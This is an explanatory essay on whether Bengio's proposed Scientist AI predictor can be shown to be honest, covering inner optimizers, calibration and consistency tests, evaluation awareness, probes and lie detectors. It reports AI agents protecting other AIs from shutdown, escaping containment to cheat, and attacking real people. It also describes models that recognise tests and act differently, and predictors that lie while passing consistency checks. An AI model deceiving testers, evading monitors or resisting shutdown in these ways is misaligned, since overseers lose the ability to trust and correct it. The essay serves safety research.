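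| How the errors are related | Independent errors needed | Fraction of predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply is a separate error | 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| All replies to one user share a cause | 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Ten kinds of reply each have their own cause | 10 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One cause produces every error | 1 | 1% |

Neural networks are useful because they learn general patterns and apply them to new questions, which makes their answers related. LawZero's argument for accuracy depends on this, since LawZero expects the network to use one representation of "safe" in a vast number of sentences. A mistake in that representation would then affect all of those sentences.

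An inner optimizer is an extreme case, because a single goal and the ability to plan would determine all 10,000 answers. A chance of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about the chance of getting heads on 66,000 coin tosses in a row. But suppose the network already had planning machinery for predicting people, and 20 more bits of information were enough to direct it towards a harmful goal. The chance would then be about one in a million, whether the goal required ten errors or 10,000. The figure of 20 bits is invented, and random weights don't behave exactly like random programs. Still, if one compact cause can produce all the errors a plan requires, the number of errors is a poor guide to how rare the plan is.

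Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer would either show up in the explanations or have to depart from the posterior on safety questions, which would raise its loss. Fornasiere and colleagues also expect explicit causal explanations to make goals harder to hide. These are better reasons to think that training would eventually remove a dangerous predictor than to think that R_shell is small, because a higher loss only moves the predictor to another band, and dangerous predictors would need to be rare there too.

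### Flat directions in the loss

An appendix to the paper replaces the single product with a separate bound for each band:

P(dangerous | band) ≤ exp(K + K_μ + ln N − d × Ψ).

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how much each way adds to the rarity. The other terms make danger more likely. N is the number of error patterns that would be dangerous, K_μ allows for a random start that happens to favour them, and K measures how far training could single out dangerous predictors through features such as gradients. Bengio and colleagues hope that d × Ψ is far larger than the rest.

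In the simplest case, a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose 1% of the directions matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 10% of its total squared error lies in them. With a million directions, the paper's formula implies that fewer than about 1 in 10³¹⁰⁰⁰ predictors are dangerous. This upper bound rises to about 1 in 10³¹ with 1,000 directions and about 1 in 1,400 with 100.

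The result therefore depends heavily on d. Bengio and colleagues describe d as roughly the number of possible questions, which is enormous. But one set of weights produces all the answers, so there may be far fewer ways for them to vary independently.

They also acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie along "flat directions", changes to a predictor that barely affect its loss. Underestimating rare harms may be one of these, because it adds so little to the expected loss. Giving safety questions a fixed share of the training objective makes this direction steeper, but only slightly when both the share and the penalty for underestimating are small.

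Random initialization can help a little if the network starts by giving every event a probability near 0.5, because it is then far from giving any harm a probability near zero. But a predictor close to the posterior has to report very low risks for most harmless answers, so this advantage probably fades at the low losses developers want to reach.

### A weaker result and a possible test

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As training continues, the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions of interest, and its guardrail approaches the one the posterior would produce. If that ideal guardrail keeps the total added risk below A_safe, the real system does too in the limit.

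This result doesn't need C_bad or R_shell, but it applies only in the limit, which no real predictor reaches. An aim that affected one answer in a billion could persist for a very long time while average accuracy improved. The result also uses the posterior to measure harm, as Theorem 5.26 does, so neither addresses Christiano's argument that the posterior might be untrustworthy.

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could refute a claim that R_shell is small. Developers would train many predictors from different random starts, group them into narrow bands of loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would count against the claim. But a deliberate search can find dangerous predictors even if they are extremely rare, so only random samples can show what fraction is dangerous. And if the samples come from trained predictors, a high dangerous fraction could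 mean that C_bad is large rather than R_shell.

Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less. If developers examined 1,000 randomly sampled predictors and correctly judged all of them safe, they could be 95% confident that the dangerous fraction was below about 0.3%. That would be useful, but it is far above 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. An inner optimizer that recognised the test might also pass it. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests alone can't certify the bound, and suggest using methods from statistical physics to estimate how common different kinds of predictor are at each level of loss.

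They propose a separate check on training, which is to test whether gradients or other features of training predict which of several predictors with similar losses are dangerous, using a measurable stand-in for danger. If they do, training has the information needed to concentrate on dangerous predictors by accident. This check would be practical on small models, and it addresses the claim that nothing in training points it towards danger.

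### Do prediction and agency separate in real models?

Early evidence comes from *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), in which Margaret Li and colleagues compared language models trained only to predict text with versions trained further on human feedback. The further training made the models better at carrying out requests but worse at predicting what comes next in arbitrary documents. They suggested that models trained on feedback keep long answers coherent by planning around certain phrases, which leads the models to assign lower probability to text without those phrases.

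The experiment suggests that training a model to act can make it a worse predictor. It doesn't show that a good predictor has no aims, because a model that predicts human writing also learns to continue text written by people who have aims.

Later work raises doubts about whether imitation is safe. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chatbots to imitate examples of insecure computer code, without rewarding them for the consequences of their outputs. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The narrow training had shifted many unrelated answers in the same direction, as would be expected if they had a shared cause. But these models had already been trained on ordinary text and then on feedback, so the result doesn't show how a predictor trained from scratch on contextualized data would behave.

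Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI systems had broken instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a side effect of seeking reward, and easier to explain as imitation of people, who protect others like themselves. *AI Safety* (2026) also suggests that imitating human drives could explain this behaviour. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses more serious incidents, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Today's agents learn both from human text and from rewards, so we can't tell from such incidents how much each kind of training contributes. If imitation is an important cause, removing reinforcement learning would not be enough, and Scientist AI would depend heavily on contextualization.

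A search found no outside critique of the 2026 theorem, only criticism of earlier versions of the proposal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design will fall into the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI, and questions whether a system that can't model itself could predict the world. The 2026 design avoids the second problem because its predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. But that also gives any inner optimizer the knowledge it would need to use those effects.

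A reader of the 2025 proposal thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. For example, a model that rates chess moves becomes a chess-playing agent if someone makes the moves it rates highest. The same reader expected the proposed safeguards to fail against superhuman systems, which could get around them.

A defender of the approach replied that agency comes in degrees and depends on training. A system rewarded according to a company's share price over several years is almost certain to become a powerful agent if it becomes competent at all. A system trained on its immediate outputs, with no feedback from their effects, is much less likely to become one, though it could still do so by accident.

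Another participant pointed out that this comparison holds the amount of training fixed. If a pure predictor needed far more computing power to become as useful as an agent, the extra training could bring back some of the agency the design was meant to avoid. An experiment to test whether prediction can be separated from agency would therefore have to compare systems of equal ability, even if one took much more training.

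## Testing reports from the outside

Testers can learn something about a finished predictor from its answers, without access to its weights or training. The simplest tests use questions whose correct answers later become known.

### Measuring calibration

Testers measure calibration by collecting forecasts, waiting for the outcomes, and grouping the forecasts by probability. They then compare each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. Suppose the chemical plant's predictor has answered 1,000 questions whose outcomes are now known.

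| Average forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 60 | 12% | 2 points |
| 0.4 | 300 | 135 | 45% | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 10 points |

The average gap, weighted by each group's share of the questions, is called the expected calibration error. Here it is 4.5 percentage points, some of which could be due to chance. In the first group, chance typically moves the frequency by about 1.3 points, so a gap of 2 is weak evidence of miscalibration. In the last group, chance typically moves it by about 2.1 points, so a gap of 10 is strong evidence of overconfidence.

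Grouping can also hide errors. If all 100 of the weather events in the last group had happened, but only 80 of the 100 events involving chemicals, the group would still look perfectly calibrated, because 180 of its 200 events had happened. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for each subject that matters to users, which leaves fewer questions in each group.

The best public evidence on current systems comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an early round, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and that the trend pointed to parity in late 2026. Parity seems to have come slightly earlier.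 The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models, also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

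The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that so many AI systems enter that one may eventually come out ahead by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but both objections are reasonable. The scores also combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so equal scores don't show that the AI systems are as well calibrated as the human forecasters.

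A high score doesn't show that a system reports beliefs of its own, either. ForecastBench scores forecasts on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, calculates that a forecaster who simply submitted the market price shown with each question would score 70.93%. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher than this baseline and the superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher, but no entry beat it significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons. A human simulator that only repeated what traders believe would therefore look like a good forecaster.

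### Consistency when nobody knows the answer

Many important questions won't resolve for years, if ever, but testers can still check whether a predictor's answers are consistent with each other. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1, two wordings of the same statement must get the same probability, and a statement can't be more probable than something it implies.

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Releasing this compound tonight will injure people in the town" and 0.6 to its negation. A gambler who took these as fair prices would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if people are injured, and another $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if nobody is. The two tickets cost $1.20 and exactly one pays out, so the gambler loses $0.20 whatever happens. At least one of the two probabilities must be wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

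In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied such tests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They wrote 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants in total, asked the models each one several times, and took the median answer. The table gives the share of cases in which an inconsistency exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
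|---|---|---|
| Statement and negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers didn't explain most of this inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues found less than a fifth as many large inconsistencies when they repeated identical questions instead of paraphrasing them. When they instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its failures on negation fell to 2.9%, but its failures on paraphrases rose to 17.3%.

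Great skill doesn't guarantee consistency either. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's chances by as much as 69% when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored the board in ways that made no difference to the game. Such failures were rare in random positions, but a search designed to find them turned up to nine times more, which is a reason not to rely on random questions alone.

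Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks and eight language models, most of which answered questions in 5,000 logically related sets. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a market with a particular pricing rule. If a statement gets probability a and its negation gets b, the profit is

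V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This measure is zero when a and b sum to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.04 for the two forecasts of 0.6. Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01 as the threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs based on prediction-market questions and the paraphrase check on 56%.

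Because these questions had already resolved, Paleka and colleagues could test whether consistent forecasters were also accurate, and the results varied by consistency check. One of the most informative checks requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability that both are true. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, which is higher for worse forecasts, on market questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that violated it more tended to forecast slightly better.

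A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, so those checks are weak. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The strong correlations between consistency and accuracy also call for some caution, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent on particular checks, its accuracy did not reliably improve. They warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better.

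The usual threshold is also too lenient for the guardrail, which compares very small risks. Suppose the predictor gives injury a probability of 0.0001 but gives "nobody will be injured" only 0.99, which implies an injury risk of 0.01. The two risks differ by a factor of 100, but V is only about 0.008, so the pair passes. Testers would do better to compare the log-odds of injury, which differ by 4.6, more than enough to change a decision at the guardrail's threshold of 1.

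An honest system can also fail consistency checks if its answers affect the outcome. In the earlier petrol example, a forecast of either 0.98 or 0.2 for a shortage would be correct if published. If separate copies of the system published 0.98 for "there will be a shortage" and 0.8 for "there will be no shortage", the two would add up to 1.78 instead of 1, although each forecast would have been correct on its own. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not allow for this. Testers can avoid the problem by specifying in every question which forecast, if any, people will read.

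### Asking what is true and what people say

Bengio and colleagues give facts and claims separate forms, so testers can also ask about both "X is true" and "S said X" and check whether the answers are consistent.

Suppose the laboratory test is positive but the operators haven't yet seen the manufacturer's leaflet. The probability that the compound is harmless is 0.3. Manufacturers call 80% of harmless compounds safe and 60% of harmful ones, so the probability that the leaflet calls it safe should be

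0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66.

A predictor that gave 0.66 both for the compound being harmless and for the leaflet calling it safe might be answering the factual question with its prediction of what the manufacturer says. Testers could then ask how often manufacturers call harmless and harmful compounds safe. If the predictor gave the correct figures, 80% and 60%, its answers would be inconsistent, because a 0.66 chance that the compound is harmless implies a 0.73 chance that the leaflet calls it safe. It could make its answers consistent by reporting that manufacturers are never wrong, but testers could see from past records that this is false.

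This works only where records of the source's mistakes exist. If toxicologists all overlook the reaction with damp air and no record contradicts them, a human simulator could answer as a careful toxicologist would. Its probabilities would sum to 1, its answers to paraphrased questions would agree, and it might even sensibly estimate how often toxicologists are wrong about other things.

A dishonest predictor could pass consistency checks in much the same way. Suppose it answered every question as though the reaction with damp air were impossible. In the earlier example, it would report 0.45 for injuries instead of 0.875, and 0.55 for no injuries. No consistency check would find a contradiction, because answers based on a false premise can still obey the laws of probability. The predictor could tell this lie even without memory, since the same false premise would produce matching answers every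 time.

Known outcomes can limit how a predictor lies. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows that the rules of probability can turn calibrated predictions on some questions into calibrated predictions on related ones. For example, testers who have checked a predictor's forecasts for damp nights, and for injuries on damp and dry nights, can work out what it should forecast for injuries overall. A lie that affects many resolved questions lowers the predictor's accuracy on these tests, but they can't catch a lie that affects only questions nobody can check.

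### How many cases a rare harm requires

The guardrail depends on claims such as "the risk of injury is 1 in 10,000". Even 1,000 releases without an injury would be weak evidence for that claim, because if the true risk were 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no injuries.

To support the claim at 95% confidence, testers need enough cases that a risk of 1 in 10,000 or more would have produced at least one injury with a probability of 95%. With n independent cases and no injuries, this requires

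(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 30,000. At one release a night, that would take 82 years. A single injury along the way would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cases. And a plant with a true risk of only 1 in 100,000 would still have about a 26% chance of at least one injury in the first 30,000 releases, so a very safe plant could easily fail the test.

The cases also have to be relevant. Thirty thousand correct weather forecasts provide almost no evidence about a risk from chemicals, and neither do 30,000 releases on dry nights if the danger comes from damp air. The effects of a hidden aim are even harder to sample. If the aim affected one question in a million, a random sample of 30,000 questions would have only about a 3% chance of including an affected question.

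Testers can use fewer cases if they check each step that leads to an accident separately. If a valve fails in 2% of releases, 5,000 releases should include about 100 failures, enough to estimate that rate to within roughly 10%. Testers can measure how often the air is damp on ordinary nights, then multiply the rates to estimate the risk. But if damp air makes the valve more likely to fail, this method will underestimate the risk.

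It takes far more data to compare the effect of giving an answer with the effect of withholding it. A tight limit on the risk each answer may add could require estimates accurate to within 1% or better. Measuring a risk of 1 in 10,000 that precisely from outcomes alone would take about 10,000 injuries, which means about 100 million cases. No plant could run that test, and none should, given the injuries involved. When harms are rare, outside testing can expose a bad predictor, but most of the evidence that a predictor is good has to come from elsewhere.

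### Guessing and declining to answer

A system that lacks the evidence for an answer should admit it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often language models guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly, and calls this the hallucination rate. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In the firm's October results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

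If two models each failed to answer 300 questions correctly, these rates would mean 177 wrong answers from one and 12 from the other. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, so frequent guessing isn't a sign of ignorance. Training or instructions can apparently greatly change how often a model guesses without a matching change in its knowledge.

We can't tell from the hallucination rate whether a model withholds what it knows. Suppose the model with 177 wrong answers also hid its knowledge by declining 100 questions that it had previously answered correctly. It would then have 400 questions without a correct answer, and its rate would improve from 59% to 44%.

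A pure predictor can report a probability such as 0.6 or 0.8 instead of guessing or declining to answer. It may still report more confidence than the evidence justifies, which testers can measure by checking its calibration on questions with known answers. Withheld knowledge is harder to find, because a predictor that reports 0.25 for every compound would pass the same test if about a quarter of the compounds had the predicted property, even if it knew more about each one.

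### Recognising a test

All these tests depend on a system answering testers much as it answers everyone else, which is doubtful for today's leading models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before companies release them, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

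A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect what it does. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, and found strong ones in 43% of transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offered little estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

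Research on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In examples from *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less aware of being tested, and this sometimes changed whether it carried out a harmful request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The 2026 paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

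Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model's answers about harm were a poor guide to its actions, because it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

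If a model doesn't write that it suspects a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise evaluations, treats written suspicions as a lower bound on awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six openly available models. For every model, the best probe ranked a random test prompt above a random prompt from ordinary use more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

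A stateless predictor has fewer opportunities to behave differently in a test, because it returns a single number and takes no actions. If testers copy a real question exactly, including its context, they get the same answer the operators would get. An agent keeps a record of its work, so it may pick up many more clues about whether it is being tested.

Invented questions are less reliable tests, because a predictor could recognise them by their round numbers or fictional towns. It might also be able to recognise dropout, as language models can. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) traces this ability to their initial training on text.

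A predictor could also have an honest reason to answer differently in a test. Suppose testers prefer difficult cases, so half the compounds in a safety test are harmful, compared with a quarter at real plants. If the predictor recognises the test, it should start from a 0.5 probability of harm instead of 0.25. The same positive laboratory result then justifies a report of 0.875 in the test and 0.7 at a plant. Both reports are honest, but good calibration in the test doesn't guarantee good calibration at real plants.

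Testers can avoid much of this problem by using real questions. The operators could log every question they ask, and testers could later pick 1% at random and compare the answers with what happened. Nothing in a question would reveal whether testers would pick it. This wouldn't help with the rarest dangers, which might never appear in the sample, or with releases that the operators cancelled.

Testers could also change only the description of who will use the answer. They could ask for the probability that the compound turns into an irritant gas in damp air, once in a described exercise and once where the operators will act on the answer tonight. The chemistry is the same in both cases, so the probability should be too. A difference would be a serious warning sign. Agreement would be less informative, since a predictor might recognise both versions as exercises.

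## Reading beliefs from inside the network

The honest reporter and the human simulator in the toxicologist example gave the same 1,000 answers but must have computed them differently. A network turns a question into long lists of numbers, called activations, and anyone with a copy of the network can record them. If a predictor reports 0.5 even though its inner layers represent the compound's reaction with damp air, the activations may reveal what the report leaves out.

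### What would count as a belief?

Activations don't come with labels. A pattern that appears whenever a statement is true might represent truth, or only something that usually goes with it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether such a pattern is a belief:

- Accuracy: on questions the network should be able to answer, the pattern matches the truth. If it represents a probability, it does well under a proper scoring rule.
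- Coherence: the pattern obeys the laws of probability and stays the same when someone rewords a statement. This is what consistency checks require of answers, applied to activations.
- Uniformity: the same pattern means the same thing in every subject, so researchers who find it in questions about cities can use it for questions about chemistry.
- Use: the network relies on the pattern when it works out what to output.

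A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and no single standard is enough. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts, where "true" coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by scientists". Coherence doesn't exclude these alternatives, because people who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite some evidence against uniformity from work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in which the pattern for truth differed between sentences about where a city was and sentences about where it was not.

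To test whether a model uses a supposed truth pattern, researchers change the pattern in the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, shifted the pattern towards "false", and checked whether the answers got worse. If the answers get worse, the model is probably relying on the pattern.

A human simulator could still be a problem. It relies on its representation of what experts think, and that representation could meet all four standards on questions that experts get right.

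### How a linear probe works

The commonest tool for finding such a pattern is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads one layer's activations and never sees the question. Its output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.

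Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe has learned the weights 1.5 and −0.5 and the constant −0.5. For the statement that the plant's compound will injure people, the activations are 2 and 1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so the probe outputs 0.88. For the same statement about another compound, the activations are 0.5 and 1.5, the sum is −0.5, and the probe outputs 0.38. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

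Researchers train a probe by giving the network statements whose truth they know and adjusting w and b until the readings match the labels. The network doesn't change. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

Probes can also be nonlinear. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used a small neural network as a probe and got high accuracy, but the statements they used contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. It stayed low even when they included some negated sentences in the training data. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

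Separating truth from expert opinion is much harder than adding negations to a training set. If the toxicologist labels 1,000 compounds correctly, a probe trained on her labels may learn to detect either the harm or her verdict, which is the ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2. A probe has an advantage over the network's own training because it can only select among things the network already represents, and representing the harm itself would help a predictor that has to forecast hospital admissions.

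### Searching for truth without labels

If labels carry people's mistakes, one response is to do without them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They take a yes-or-no question and make two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". A probe reads the activations for each version and gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the answer is right. The method then adjusts the probe to minimise

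(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, because otherwise a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
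| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is a problem for anyone who wants to check a predictor, because if the network's belief is 0.7, a probe that reads 0.7 and 0.3 has a higher loss than one that reads 1 and 0. The method suits questions the network can answer with certainty, but pushes the probe towards false certainty on the others.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raises the more basic objection that features other than knowledge can satisfy the consistency requirement, because the formula doesn't include truth. Suppose a probe reads 1 for "yes, it is harmful" and 0 for "no" whenever the manufacturer calls a compound dangerous, and the reverse whenever the manufacturer calls it safe. The readings are consistent and confident, so the loss is zero, even though the probe detects only the manufacturer's opinion. Swapping "true" and "false" also leaves the loss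 unchanged, so someone needs a few labelled examples to tell which is which.

In practice, the method tends to find the most prominent feature in the activations. The two versions of a question differ most obviously in their final word, and Burns and colleagues remove this difference by subtracting the average activations for "yes" and for "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

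In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They compared the Burns method with several others, including probes trained on easy labelled questions. Performance fell when they added a prominent feature unrelated to correctness, such as a sycophantic tone, to solutions to maths problems. On a set of political claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead of truth, even though the prompt clearly specified truth.

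Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths with political value judgements, on which a good method should have low confidence. Many methods were at least as confident about the politics as about the maths, and one that relied only on prompts marked every liberal answer as correct. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but no technique did well on all the challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people most need these methods when nobody has the answers to check them against.

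### Models that err for Bob

A fair test of probes needs a model that represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by training each of eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition problems, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

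They sorted the questions by difficulty, trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation of developers who can check a trusted system's answers to easy questions but need the truth about hard questions from a system that may mislead them.

They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, which served as the floor. The ceiling was 0.87, the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's hard questions with the right labels. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, so the share of the lost knowledge that it recovered was

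(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53),

or about 75%. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best probe recovered 89%.

| Probe | Training questions | Share recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, reading "true" and "false" versions together | Alice's easy ones, with labels | 75% |
| Supervised, reading the question alone | Alice's easy ones, with labels | 68% |
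| Burns method | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Burns method | All of Alice's and Bob's | 15% |

The last row is discouraging because the Burns method's main attraction was that it could learn from questions nobody can label. The method was also sensitive to how questions were worded. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording for one model, the method's share fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe's fell only from 87% to 83%.

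A probe's output depends heavily on which layer it reads. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth regardless of whom the prompt named, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. At the plant, a probe on too late a layer could simply match a misleading report. Some results also look better than they are, because even a probe with random weights can score well once someone chooses which end of its scale means "true".

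Mallen and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a network can represent the truth in a readable form while its output differs from it. But their models had learned about the world before the researchers trained them to imitate Bob, and in the main experiments that training changed only a small set of added weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best probe fell from 76% to 69%. A predictor that was a human simulator from the start might never develop a separate representation of the truth for a probe to find.

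### Detecting lies in chat models

Much of the later work tries to detect lying directly. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained a probe on activations from models that had been told to be honest or deceptive. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work, found an error in the code that set the threshold, and got a detection rate of 73.2%.

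Even with the original figure, most of the probe's alarms would be false if lies were rare. Suppose 100 of a system's 100,000 reports are dishonest. The corrected probe would catch about 73 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest reports, so about 93% of its alarms would be false.

Cooney and colleagues then asked whether detectors still work when a model has learned to lie during training. Testing this requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says, and they found little evidence of such beliefs in seven families of existing test models. A model trained to say that the sky is green may instead have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex.

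They trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One believes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but says it has no information when asked directly about the user's gender. The better of the two base models they used relied on the hidden gender in 78% of new situations designed to make it relevant.

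The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

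The Apollo probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time, so part of its failure came from a threshold that no longer fitted. Training seems to have caused the drop for the "did you lie?" probe, because it scored 0.85 when the researchers instructed untrained models to hide the user's gender.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score overstates how well it works, because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. They acknowledge that the problem is partly circular. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test models whose lies can be detected in some way.

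Encouragingly, all four detectors worked better on the more capable of the 31 models told to lie, which had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools, but that researchers are far from being able to make confident claims about what a model believes.

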